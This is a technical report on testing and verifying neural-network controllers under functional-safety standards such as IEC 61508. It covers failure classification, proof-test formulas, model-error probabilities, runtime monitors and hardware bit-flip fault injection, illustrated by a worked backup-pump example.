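# Testing and verification of learned controllers in safety-critical systems

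## What is a learned controller, and what counts as its failure?

A learned controller is a control or protection function whose input-output behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a rule an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs match a set of examples or score well in simulation. When a learned controller runs in a plant, vehicle or aircraft whose failure can kill, it falls under functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with control and protection equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. Functional safety has established terms for failures and numerical limits on how often they may occur, and the international standard IEC 61508 contains most of both. Engineers developed these for hardware, which wears out, and for software that programmers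 write to a specification. A trained network is software running on hardware, but its characteristic errors come from neither wear nor programming mistakes, and this causes much of the difficulty of testing it.

### The loop and the network inside it

A control loop joins four things. Sensors measure the plant, which is the general word for the process or machine under control. A controller computes an action from the measurements. Actuators (valves, motors, pumps) carry the action out, and the plant responds, which changes what the sensors measure next. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a conference review from 2025, write the loop as three equations, with t counting time steps:

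xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, t)

yₜ = h(xₜ, t)

uₜ = κ(rₜ, yₜ, t)

Here x is the state of the plant, u the control action, y the measurement and r the target value. The function f stands for the physics, h for the sensors and κ for the control law. In a conventional controller, an engineer designs κ, perhaps as a formula or a lookup table. In a learned controller, a network f_θ with weights θ replaces κ. A simple network passes its input through a series of layers, each multiplying by a matrix of weights and then applying a fixed nonlinear function. An engineer can run the network on any input, but no line in it corresponds to a rule such as "above this temperature, open the valve".

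Using a learned controller doesn't change the rest of the loop or the consequences of a wrong action. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) conclude that a trained model gets its safety integrity level (SIL, one of four bands of required reliability) by the same method as any other controller, because hazard analysis treats the controller as a black box. Only the way of showing that the model meets that level may have to change.

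CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has several projects of this sort. One is a network for regulating a cooling tower. It imitates model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem over the predicted future at every step, but replaces that calculation with one pass through the layers. Another project uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to steer a beamline. Fink and colleagues also include networks that only estimate a parameter or model the physics, as in CERN's work on radiation monitors. This report does not count those as controllers, although a controller may act on their outputs.

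Learned controllers predate the current wave of machine learning. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) traces neural networks in process control back to about two decades before the review. It also describes NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, which combined training before operation with training during it, and the "end-to-end" approach to self-driving cars, in which a network takes in raw sensor data and outputs driving actions. When training happens matters for testing because a network trained only offline has fixed weights and always gives the same output for the same input, while one that keeps learning in service may no longer behave as it did when engineers tested it. The discussion from here on assumes fixed weights.

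### Continuous control and protection on demand

The cooling tower, the beamline and the aircraft all need continuous control, whereas a protection function does nothing visible for years until it has to act. Its conventional form is trip logic, a short rule that triggers an action when a measurement crosses its limit.

A hypothetical plant has a cooling circuit and a backup pump. A trained network reads the coolant's temperature and flow and outputs a command to start the pump or leave it off. The main cooling fails badly enough to need the backup once every ten years on average. Each such occasion is called a demand, and starting the pump is the safety function. Hand-written trip logic would start the pump if either the temperature or the flow crossed its limit. A designer might want a network because it can respond to combinations of readings, such as a temperature still within its limit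 while the flow falls in a pattern that has preceded trouble.

Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) describes the three modes of operation in IEC 61508. In low-demand mode, the function acts only on demand, and demands come no more than once a year. In high-demand mode, they come more often than that. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation. Lundteigen (2024) notes that an older criterion in the standard also separated low from high demand at two demands per test interval. The pump is well within the low-demand category.

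The mode settles which measure of failure makes sense. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a reprint of guidance from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), has the low-demand relation in one line:

PFDavg = h / d

where d is the rate of demands, h is the rate of hazardous events, and PFDavg is the average probability that the function fails when a demand comes. For the pump d is 0.1 per year. If the function fails on one demand in a thousand, the plant meets an uncooled emergency at a rate of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per year, or once in 10,000 years.

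Averaging over time makes sense because a failed protection function does no harm until a demand arrives, and somebody may repair it first. Suppose a relay in the pump's start circuit breaks and stays broken for six months, until the next test. With one demand in ten years, the chance that a demand falls within those six months is about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, a technician finds the fault before the plant needs the pump. In Lundteigen's example of a valve, a test will probably reveal a failure in time for a repair if the valve is in low-demand use, but a failure in continuous use has immediate consequences. For continuous control, the frequency of dangerous failures therefore equals the frequency of hazardous events, unless some other protection prevents them. The measure for continuous control is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

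The required numbers can therefore look very different. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, cite 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for fly-by-wire flight control in airliners and 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for some nuclear reactor protection systems. They call the second requirement relatively modest, and it is, because the protection system is seldom needed.

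The bands below combine the tables in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) and Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements*. The risk reduction factor is 1/PFDavg.

| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH, per hour (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
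| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL 2 function fails less than once in 100 demands in low-demand use, and less than once in 100 years in high-demand use. Analog Devices' *Hardware Reliability Metrics* explains that the two columns coincide at one demand per year if a year is taken as 10,000 hours. At any other demand rate, the same SIL allows different risks in the two columns. At the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻³ per demand, the pump, with one demand in ten years, produces a hazardous event every 10⁸ hours. A continuous controller at the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour produces one every 10⁷ hours, which is ten times as often.

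### Safe or dangerous, detected or latent

Failure is defined relative to a required function. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. The valve is slow but still working if it takes 14 seconds, and has failed if it takes 16. A trained network has no written specification for each of its outputs, so the standard for failure has to come from the plant. Fink and colleagues separate functional requirements ("the temperature should stabilize around 30°C") from safety requirements ("the temperature must never go above 60°C"). A network that holds the coolant at 34°C performs poorly against those requirements, but it has not failed in the safety sense.

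Engineers then sort failures by effect and by visibility. A safe failure triggers the safety function when nobody needs it, or makes that more likely. It costs production. A dangerous failure stops the function from working when the plant needs it. Detected failures show themselves at once through automatic diagnostics, and undetected ones stay hidden until a test or a demand. The word "latent" here means the undetected dangerous kind, which IEC 61508 abbreviates to DU. For the pump, the grid looks like this:

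| | Diagnostics reveal it | It stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A fault that does not block the start raises a minor alarm | A drifting sensor reads too hot, and one day the pump starts without need |
| Dangerous | The temperature signal goes dead and an alarm reports it | The start relay has seized; nobody knows until a test or a demand |

Readers from the car industry will know "latent" in a narrower sense. Dual-point failures are a major concern in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* gives the example of a fault in a safety-related element combined with a fault in the mechanism that guards it. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* defines a latent fault as a multiple-point fault that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not notice within a set interval. A failed monitor behind a working network would be latent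 in that sense, but the seized relay would not, because it makes the pump fail without a second fault.

With a trained classifier, the designer can trade safe failures against dangerous ones by moving a threshold. Braband and Schäbe work through a deliberately simple case, which carries over to the pump. Suppose the network reduces its readings to one score, and the pump starts when the score exceeds z. Scores follow a normal distribution with mean m₀ and spread σ₀ when all is well, and another with mean m₁ and spread σ₁ in a real demand. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

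needless start: α = 1 − Φ((z − m₀)/σ₀)

missed demand: β = Φ((z − m₁)/σ₁)

With means of 0 and 6 and both standard deviations at 1, a threshold of 3 gives β = 0.00135, which is in the SIL 2 band. Lowering the threshold to 2 reduces β to 0.00003, which is in the SIL 4 band. But α rises from 0.00135 to 0.023, so with one independent reading a minute, needless starts increase from about two a day to about 33, which no operator would accept. The SIL 4 figure also deserves very little confidence, because it depends on the far tail of an assumed distribution. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because in practice nobody may take the normal distribution for granted.

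### Random hardware failures, and everything else

The remaining way to divide failures is by cause, and trained networks fit this division poorly. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the definitions from IEC 61508. A random hardware failure occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware. A systematic failure has a deterministic link to a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove it. Under a note to the definitions, every failure that is not a random hardware failure is systematic. According to another note, engineers can predict the rates of random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not those of systematic failures.

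Reliability figures that count only hardware failures leave out a learned controller's mistakes. The 61508 Association calculates an average probability of failure on demand (PFDavg) of 0.00129 for a pressure protection function with three transmitters, redundant logic and two shutoff valves. The logic contributes 0.0000019 of that, about 0.15%. The calculation covers only component failures, on the assumption that careful development has dealt with mistakes in the program. If the logic used a trained network that missed one demand in a thousand with every component working, the true probability of failure would nearly double, but the calculated figure would stay the same.

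The division between random and systematic failures was never perfectly clean. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that the failure rates plant operators experience include both kinds and are often higher than the manufacturers' figures, and that some systematic failures recur because nobody corrected the cause. Still, relays and valves do fail randomly, and engineers can measure those failures separately.

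### Where a model error belongs

A model error is a dangerous wrong output that the network gives while all the hardware works correctly. It is a systematic failure under a literal reading of IEC 61508, because the same readings will produce the same wrong output every time, on every copy of the network.

Yet an operator who watched the pump for several centuries would see it start on most demands and fail to start on a few, seemingly by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explained this for ordinary software. They argue that "systematic" describes the mechanism by which a fault turns into a failure, while the process people observe in service is random because nobody knows which inputs will come next or which of them the program will get wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand show this in a diagram where a fault is already present and a condition that can trigger it occurs with some probability p, so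 the failure also occurs with probability p.

For a network the argument fits in one line. Let X be the readings at a demand, let p(x) be their probability density (the operating profile, restricted to demands), and let D be the set of readings on which the network wrongly leaves the pump off. Then

PFD from model error = P(X ∈ D) = ∫_D p(x) dx

Training fixed D, so only X is random. Later testing can at best find out where D lies.

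Suppose a network misses slow losses of flow but handles every other emergency, and one demand in 500 is a slow loss. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 range. With one demand every ten years, the plant would have an uncooled emergency about once in 5,000 years. If the same network were installed in a plant with the same demand rate but older pipework, where one demand in 20 is a slow loss, the probability would be 0.05 and the interval would shrink to 200 years. A relay's failure rate also depends on where it operates, but much less. Because a model-error probability depends on both the network and its operating profile, a certificate that gives the probability without the profile is incomplete.

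Classifying failures by their visibility works no better. A relay that seizes has changed from a working state, and diagnostics or a test can check for that change. The flaw in the network is present from the first day and involves no such change, although the failure occurs only during a demand. Hardware self-tests don't detect the flaw because the hardware is working correctly.

Braband and Schäbe propose counting model errors as random failures. They would allocate part of the permitted rate of dangerous random failures to the network, because its behaviour is predictable only statistically. This is sound for calculating total risk, since a plant's risk includes every missed demand whatever its cause, and Littlewood and Strigini's argument leaves no good reason to deny one class of causes a probability. But "random" normally implies assumptions about independence and repair that don't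 hold for model errors. Two start relays that each fail on one demand in a thousand will, apart from shared causes, fail together on one in a million. But two copies of one network reading the same temperature and flow make the same model errors, so the second copy gives no protection against them. Replacing a seized relay removes the failure, but replacing the network's chip doesn't remove a model error if the same weights are loaded again.

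## What does a periodic proof test find, and what does it miss?

The proof test is the routine way to look for latent failures such as the seized relay in the pump's start circuit. Green (2016), in *Proof Testing*, gives the IEC 61508 definition: a periodic test that detects dangerous hidden failures, so that a repair can return the system to an "as new" condition or as close to it as is practical. For the pump, a technician might warm the temperature sensor past its limit once a year, check that the relay closes and the pump reaches full flow, and replace whatever didn't work. IADC's *Periodic Tests*, a glossary entry taken from an ISO report, describes the target as hidden failures "which may have occurred in the meantime". That description covers the relay but not a model error, because a model error is present from the first day.

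### One channel and a perfect test

A channel is one complete chain from the sensors through the logic to the pump. Let λ be its rate of latent dangerous failures and T the time between tests. If the channel works at time 0 and λ is constant, the probability that it has failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt, for small λt

A demand is equally likely at any moment between two tests, so the chance that it meets a failed channel is the average of F over the interval. Lundteigen works out the integral:

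PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

A failure between two tests happens, on average, halfway through the interval T, so it stays hidden for T/2. Suppose the pump's channel has a latent failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one in about 114 years, and is tested yearly (T = 8,760 hours). Its PFDavg is then approximately λT/2 = 0.00438 (0.00437 without the approximation), which is in the SIL 2 band.

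The probability of failure climbs from zero after each test to 0.00876 just before the next one, then drops back. A plant can lower the average by testing more often, since halving T halves PFDavg, or by installing a second channel. NTNU's *Calculation of System Reliability Metrics* gives a PFDavg of (λT)²/3 for two independent channels when either one is enough, or about 0.000026 with the pump's numbers. Shared causes of failure would make the true figure much higher.

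### Failures that the test cannot reveal

The drop back to zero depends on a perfect test. In *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, Rausand and Lundteigen write that this requires testing under the same conditions as a demand, revealing every latent failure without causing new ones, and repairing the channel to as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes realistic enough.

Some of the faults a proof test misses are mundane. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port, so the test can't reveal a blockage in the main ports. They also describe a valve that closes in every test but lacks the force to close against the high pressure of a real emergency. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical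 Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, point out that only a test under real conditions can be considered complete, but that for fire, toxic gas or overpressure such a test may create more danger than it prevents.

Let C, the coverage, be the share of the latent failure rate that the test can reveal. The remaining failures stay hidden until a demand exposes them or until somebody overhauls or replaces the whole channel after a service life L. Rausand and Lundteigen treat the two groups as separate items, each with its own interval:

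PFDavg ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

With C = 0.9 and L = 87,600 hours, or ten years, the pump's channel has

0.9 × 0.00438 + 0.1 × 0.0438 = 0.0039 + 0.0044 = 0.0083

The 10% of failures that the test misses add more to the average probability of failure than the 90% it finds, because they stay hidden ten times as long. The channel's average is still within the SIL 2 band, but its probability of failure reaches about 0.017 by the end of the tenth year. Slightly lower coverage or a longer service life can push the average out of the band too. Rausand and Lundteigen use the same λ, T and L in an example with 80% coverage, for which the formula gives 0.0123. Control Global's *SIS* makes this point about service life, and doubling L to twenty years at 90% coverage gives 0.0127.

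So the value of C matters a great deal, and for hardware, a plant can estimate it from maintenance records. Brissaud and colleagues do this for oxygen transmitters that had a quick inspection every three months and a full test every year. They assume records equivalent to 96 transmitter-years, in which the quick inspections revealed 16 failures and the full tests another 35. From these counts they estimate that the inspections cover 42% of the failure rate. The calculation only works because the full test reveals what the inspections missed. Nobody has a full test for model errors, so a plant can't measure its tests' coverage of them this way.

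### The term without a T in it

Suppose now that the trained network misses one demand in 200 while all the hardware works, so that its model-error probability p is 5 × 10⁻³ per demand. Both causes can defeat the safety function, and at these small values their probabilities very nearly add:

PFDavg ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2 + p = 0.0083 + 0.0050 = 0.0133

The function has dropped from SIL 2 to SIL 1. With one demand every ten years, an uncooled emergency would occur on average about once in 750 years instead of once in 1,200. Any p above about 0.0017 would have moved the function out of SIL 2.

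A monthly test would reduce the first term from 0.0039 to 0.0003 and the total to 0.0097, which is just inside SIL 2 again. But p doesn't depend on T, so it is still 0.0050, more than half of the total. No test interval could get the total below 0.0094. Testing also takes the pump out of service, and Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, add this downtime as a separate term. If a test takes four hours while the plant runs without a substitute, the downtime term is 4/8,760 = 0.0005 for yearly tests and 4/730 = 0.0055 for monthly ones. Monthly testing would therefore add 0.0050 in downtime, more than the 0.0036 it removes from the first term.

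Reliability engineers already use a constant of this kind. The PDS method, described by Hauge and colleagues and widely used in the Norwegian petroleum industry, adds a probability of "test independent failures" to the PFDavg. These are hidden failures that only a real demand reveals, such as a programming error in a part of the logic that the test never exercises. *On industrial practices and use of the PDS method* (Lundteigen, 2016) gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ per component as the usual value and calls the measure pragmatic rather than theoretical. The value assumed for the pump's network is ten times as high.

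Lundteigen also describes the alternative of treating these failures as the uncovered part of an imperfect test. This would be a mistake for a trained network, because the term (1 − C)λL/2 starts at zero and grows over the years, as if the network slowly acquired its errors, whereas p has its full value at the first demand. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran into the same problem in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*. They derived a reliability function for machine-learning models that fell with every use, objected to it because software doesn't degrade with usage, and proposed an estimate that stays constant however often the model runs.

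### Faults that a test of the installed controller can reveal

Many things can still fail around a network whose weights were fixed at the factory, and most of these failures are ordinary latent ones to which the λT/2 formula applies.

Somebody may have loaded an older version of the network, or a memory fault may have altered some of the weights. A checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, will reveal either if it differs from the number recorded when engineers approved the network. But it only covers the stored file. The program that prepares the readings may divide the temperature by the wrong constant or pass temperature and flow in the wrong order, and the checksum of the weights will still match. Stored input-output pairs can reveal this. The technician runs recorded readings through the installed controller and compares the results with those from the approved version.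 (Faults in the chip itself need further tests, which the next section describes.)

Comparing the network's internal scores, within a small tolerance for rounding, is a far more sensitive test than comparing its start commands. Suppose an altered weight changes the command on only 1% of inputs. Comparing commands on 200 stored pairs, drawn at random, would then reveal the change with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. The same alteration probably shifts the score slightly on a much larger share of inputs, without moving it across the threshold.

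The effect of sensor drift is harder to predict with a network than with conventional trip logic, where a thermometer that reads 3°C too low delays the trip by exactly 3°C. A network combines its readings in ways that nobody wrote down, and a drifted reading can produce a combination that never occurred in training. Shorthill and colleagues simulated a loss of coolant flow in an experimental reactor, with a network estimating the temperature at the centre of the fuel from a flow and a coolant temperature. When they let the coolant temperature reading drift upward by 0.1°C per second, about 65% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10°C, compared with about 16% over 255 comparable simulations without drift. The comparison is rough, since the drift figure comes from a single simulation and real sensors drift far more slowly, but it suggests that a calibration tolerance chosen for trip logic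 may be too loose for a network. Engineers can check this in advance by shifting the inputs of stored demand cases and noting how large a shift makes the network miss one.

The test has to begin at the sensor. Feeding recorded data to a learned controller in software can cover thousands of cases in seconds, but it misses sensor failures. Rausand and Lundteigen calculate the coverage, C, of a partial valve test as a weighted sum over the ways the valve can fail, and the same method gives the coverage lost by bypassing the sensors. Suppose sensors account for 40% of the pump channel's latent failure rate, the controller's hardware and stored data for 10%, and the relay and pump for 50%. A test that injects data behind the sensors and then starts the pump might find 95% of the failures in the last two groups and none in the first, so that C = 0.57. PFDavg is then 0.021, not counting model errors.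 If the technician heats the real sensor and varies the real flow, and finds 90% of the sensor failures as well, C rises to 0.93 and PFDavg falls to 0.0071.

A change in the plant is harder to find, because nothing in the controller has failed. New pipework or a relocated flow meter can alter the readings that precede an emergency. The checksum still matches and every sensor is accurate, but p has changed along with the operating profile. Comparing the past year's logs with the training data can give a warning, but the logs cover almost entirely normal operation. With one demand in ten years, they may contain no examples of the conditions that precede an emergency. The plant's modification records are probably a better source.

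### The monitor that nobody has needed yet

Designers often add a runtime monitor, which checks whether the network's output may be used, and a fallback, such as plain trip logic, which takes over when the monitor rejects that output. Like the pump, both may go unused for years. If the monitor's process has crashed or the switch to the fallback has jammed, the plant runs exactly as before.

This is one place where the test interval does affect model errors. Suppose a working monitor catches a share m of the dangerous ones and hands over to a working fallback, and let q be the average probability that this arrangement has failed unnoticed. If q is independent of the model errors, the probability that a model error gets through is

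p_eff = p × [1 − m(1 − q)]

Suppose m is 0.9 (a later section deals with how well monitors work) and the monitor and fallback together have a latent failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. With a perfect yearly test, q is 0.044 and p_eff is 0.0007. The total for the pump is 0.0090, which is back in SIL 2. If nobody tests the monitor for ten years, q averages 0.33, p_eff is 0.0020 and the total is 0.0103, which is in SIL 1. A plant that relies on a monitor to make its network acceptable should therefore test the monitor at least as carefully as the pump.

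The technician feeds in readings that the monitor must reject, such as an impossible jump in temperature or a flow signal that has stopped updating, and measures how long the fallback takes to start the pump. The test has to continue until the pump starts because the jammed switch comes after the monitor, so an alarm alone would not reveal it. The test also does not show whether the monitor would catch the network's actual errors, which is a question about m.

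### Old test cases and fresh ones

Repeated runs of the stored pairs can be mistaken for new evidence about model errors. Suppose the supplier provides 10,000 demand cases with the correct response to each, the network gets all of them right, and the plant repeats the run every year for twenty years. The maintenance log then contains 200,000 correct responses, but they are no more evidence about model errors than the first 10,000 were.

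Once a network has passed the set, and as long as neither the weights nor the calculation has changed,

P(it passes again | p) = 1, for every value of p

A good network and a bad one are equally certain to pass, so by Bayes' rule the result can't change the estimate of p. Replay belongs in the test because a pass shows that the weights and the calculation are probably unchanged. The argument doesn't apply after retraining, because the outputs are no longer known in advance. The old cases are then informative again, unless engineers used them in the retraining.

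Fresh cases are different. If n cases come independently from the operating profile, restricted to demands, and someone knows the correct response to each, then the chance that at least one reveals a model error is

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95% gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). For p = 10⁻³ that is 2,995 cases. For the pump's network, with p = 5 × 10⁻³, it is 598. (What a run without any errors proves about p is a separate calculation, which a later section takes up.)

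The difficulty is obtaining 598 fresh demands. The pump has one every ten years, so even a fleet of a hundred identical plants would need about sixty years. Readings taken a second apart during one emergency are so alike that they count as little more than one case. Hauge and colleagues suggest that planned and unplanned shutdowns can serve as tests of ordinary safety equipment if the records contain the same information as a proof test would. A learned controller's owner should save the readings from every such event, but there won't be hundreds of them. Most of the cases will have to come from simulation or a test rig, and the p estimated from them is then the p for simulated demands.

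There is also little reason to spread the 598 cases over several years. Running sixty fresh cases at each annual test would have a 26% chance of finding an error in the pump's network in the first year and about a 95% chance by the tenth, but the plant would rely on the faulty network in the meantime. The errors are all present at the start, so it is better to run all 598 cases before installation. After that, fresh cases are worth running when the weights, the plant, or engineers' knowledge of the demands it may face has changed.

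### What the test should contain

It is unclear whether anyone has published a proof-test procedure specifically for learned controllers. Shorthill and colleagues' method for machine-learning models in nuclear control systems compares each new input with the training data while the plant runs, so it is a monitor rather than a periodic proof test. The draft third edition of IEC 61508's part on definitions, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology, but these terms are not a test procedure. The steps below are therefore derived from the failures described above.

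| Step | What it can reveal | Bearing on model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Compare checksums of the weights, program and settings with the approved record | Corruption, wrong version | None |
| Replay stored readings and compare the network's scores | Wrong scaling, swapped inputs, faulty calculation | None while the network is unchanged |
| Apply known temperatures and flows to the real sensors | Drift, blocked lines, wiring faults | Shows whether the network still gets correct readings |
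| Start the pump through its normal output, at working pressure | Seized relay, weak motor | None |
| Feed in readings the monitor must reject, and time the fallback | Dead monitor, jammed switch | Keeps the protection against them working |
| Check logs and modification records against the training conditions | Changed plant or operating profile | Warns that p may have changed |
| After a change, run fresh cases with known correct responses | Model errors | Reveals one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ |
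| Remove all test signals and overrides, then repeat the checksums | Faults that the test itself caused | None |

The last step matters because a technician who leaves the network reading from the file of stored cases has disabled the safety function until the next test. Hauge and colleagues use a detector left in override after a test as a standard example of a systematic failure, and a controller has more places than a detector where an override can be forgotten.

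Most of these steps increase C and so reduce the hardware part of the PFDavg. Only the fresh cases can reveal a model error directly. When they do, the technician has nothing to replace, and the finding has to go back to the people who trained the network. The plant needs to agree in advance on what happens until they have an answer. If the plant still has plain trip logic, the obvious choice would be to put it in charge of the pump.

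### Whether a trained model can be "as good as new"

Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* describes "as good as new" as the calculation assumption that the probability of failure returns to its initial value after each periodic test. For a relay, that value is taken as zero. The assumption is optimistic because a repaired relay in an ageing cabinet isn't really new.

Reloading the approved file restores a trained model's weights exactly, which no repair of a relay can achieve. The probability of failure then returns to its initial value, p. The model is literally as good as new, but reloading does not remove model errors, because they were all present in the new network.

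If the plant has changed, p may have risen, and reloading the file won't bring it down. Engineers must either undo the changes to the plant or retrain the network. Retraining produces a different network with different errors, which may catch the slow losses of flow but miss some emergency that the old one handled. Engineers therefore can't reuse the old p after retraining and have to estimate it again, with demand cases that played no part in the retraining.

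## How are faults in the chip that runs the network detected?

Replaying stored readings in a proof test can reveal a faulty chip, but only on the day of the test. Designers therefore add automatic diagnostics, which test the chip or check its results while the plant runs.

### Bit flips, stuck bits and ageing

A transient fault changes a bit without damaging the circuit. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) lists neutrons from cosmic rays and alpha particles from radioactive traces in the chip's own materials among the causes near the ground. A flipped bit in the middle of a calculation disappears when the next value overwrites it. But a controller typically loads its weights once and then only reads them, so a flipped bit in a weight stays wrong until the weights are reloaded.

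One flip rate the paper gives for on-chip memory, 1.33 × 10⁻²⁴ per bit per nanosecond, equals 4.8 × 10⁻¹² per bit per hour. At that rate, the pump's network would have one flip in about 150 years if it has 5,000 weights of 32 bits each, and a network with ten million such weights would have about 13 a year. Another figure in the same paper, a 10% chance of a flip per month in a network of about that size, implies a rate about ten times lower, so these results are only rough.

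A permanent fault is physical damage. Engineers usually model it as a stuck-at fault, in which one bit always reads 0 or always reads 1, whatever value the circuit writes to it. Ageing can cause permanent faults gradually. Strauch (2024), in *Non-interfering On-line and In-field SoC Testing*, describes two wear mechanisms that slow individual gates, bias temperature instability and hot carrier injection, and a third, dielectric breakdown, that eventually destroys a transistor. A slowed gate may produce its result too late for the next clock tick, and this may happen only when the chip is hot.

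The effect also depends on where the fault occurs. Many chips for neural networks contain a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply a weight by an incoming value, add the product to a running sum and pass results to their neighbours. *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults* (Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues, 2024) explains that a fault in a unit's weight register corrupts only that unit's contribution, but a fault in the link that carries activations (the values passed from one layer to the next) corrupts the input of every unit further along the row. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) simulates an array in which one wrong control bit makes a unit skip a multiplication, and another replaces its running sum with the sum from the unit above and sends the error down the column.

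### One weight, five values

The standard 32-bit format stores a number as a sign bit s, an 8-bit exponent e and a 23-bit fraction m:

value = (−1)ˢ × (1 + m/2²³) × 2^(e − 127)

A weight of 0.15625 is 1.25 × 2⁻³, so e is 124, or 01111100 in binary. A single flipped bit can turn it into any of these:

| Flipped bit | Weight becomes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15625 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.156250015 |
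| Lowest exponent bit | 0.3125 |
| Highest exponent bit | 5.3 × 10³⁷ |
| Sign bit | −0.15625 |

The flip in the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by one part in ten million, far less than any sensor error. The flip in the highest exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. Ait Alama and colleagues found the same pattern with stuck bits in four simulated image classifiers. Exponent bits stuck at 1 did the most damage, while those stuck at 0 mostly did no harm. The highest exponent bit is already 0 in every weight smaller than 2, so a fault that holds it at 0 changes nothing.

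Many embedded chips store weights as 8-bit integers between −128 and 127. Flipping one bit then changes a weight by at most 128, half the range. This limit probably explains why several studies surveyed by Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found integer or fixed-point networks more robust to bit flips than floating-point ones.

### How a fault stays hidden

Suppose one unit in the pump's network measures how much faster the flow is falling than it should. The weight of 0.15625 connects this unit to a score, and the pump starts when the score exceeds 3. During a slow loss of flow, the unit outputs 20, which adds 3.1 to the score and starts the pump. If the weight's sign bit has flipped, the unit subtracts 3.1 instead, and the pump stays off. In normal operation the unit outputs zero, so the score is the same with or without the fault. The enormous weight from the exponent flip would be safer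 here, because even a slight abnormal fall in flow would start the pump.

Hardware masks faults in other ways too. A bit stuck at 0 has no effect on data that already has a 0 there, so Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions*, count a stuck-at fault as active only when the stuck value differs from the correct bit. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults*, identify two more masks: rounding, which discards low-order errors, and the common ReLU function, which replaces every negative value with zero. The pump's threshold can also mask a fault that only lowers the score. Such a fault could corrupt every calculation for a year without changing any command, because the correct command in normal operation is to leave the pump off.

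Suppose a fault visibly changes the output on a fraction *a* of normal readings. With one independent reading a minute, the chance that the fault goes unnoticed for a year is (1 − *a*)^525,600, which is 0.5% if *a* is 10⁻⁵ and 100% if *a* is zero. Normal use therefore exposes most of the faults it can trigger, and the faults still hidden when a demand occurs are mainly those that only a demand triggers.

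The λT/2 formula from the previous section applies to weight flips, where T is now the time between reloads of the weights. If one weight flip in a hundred makes the network miss demands, the 5,000-weight network would have a PFDavg from flips of about 0.00003 at the higher of the two flip rates, which is negligible beside the 0.0044 for the rest of the channel. The network with ten million weights would have about 0.06. Reloading its weights every day from a protected copy would reduce this to about 0.0002.

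### Fault injection

To replace an assumption like "one in a hundred" with a measurement, engineers put faults into the chip, or a simulation of it, and count the consequences. Jonckers and colleagues did this with a simulated 8-bit systolic array:

1. Run the network on an input without any fault and save the output.
2. Choose a random one-bit storage cell in the array and a random clock cycle.
3. Flip that bit at that cycle and run the same input to the end.
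4. Compare the two outputs and classify the fault: no difference, a numerical difference with the same decision, or a changed decision.

The 32-bit accumulator, which holds the running sums, was the most sensitive to bit flips. A flip in one of its high bits causes a large error, and a sum stays there for many cycles. In a simple three-layer network that reads handwritten digits, about 25% of the flips in the accumulator changed the decision, compared with at most about 2.5% in LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the same digits. A version of LeNet for colour photographs reached 30%. Jonckers and colleagues attribute the increase to this version's lower accuracy (70.8%, compared with 98.6% on digits), which leaves smaller margins between right and wrong answers. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of the different images, but their explanation is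 a reason to test the pump's network on demands close to its threshold.

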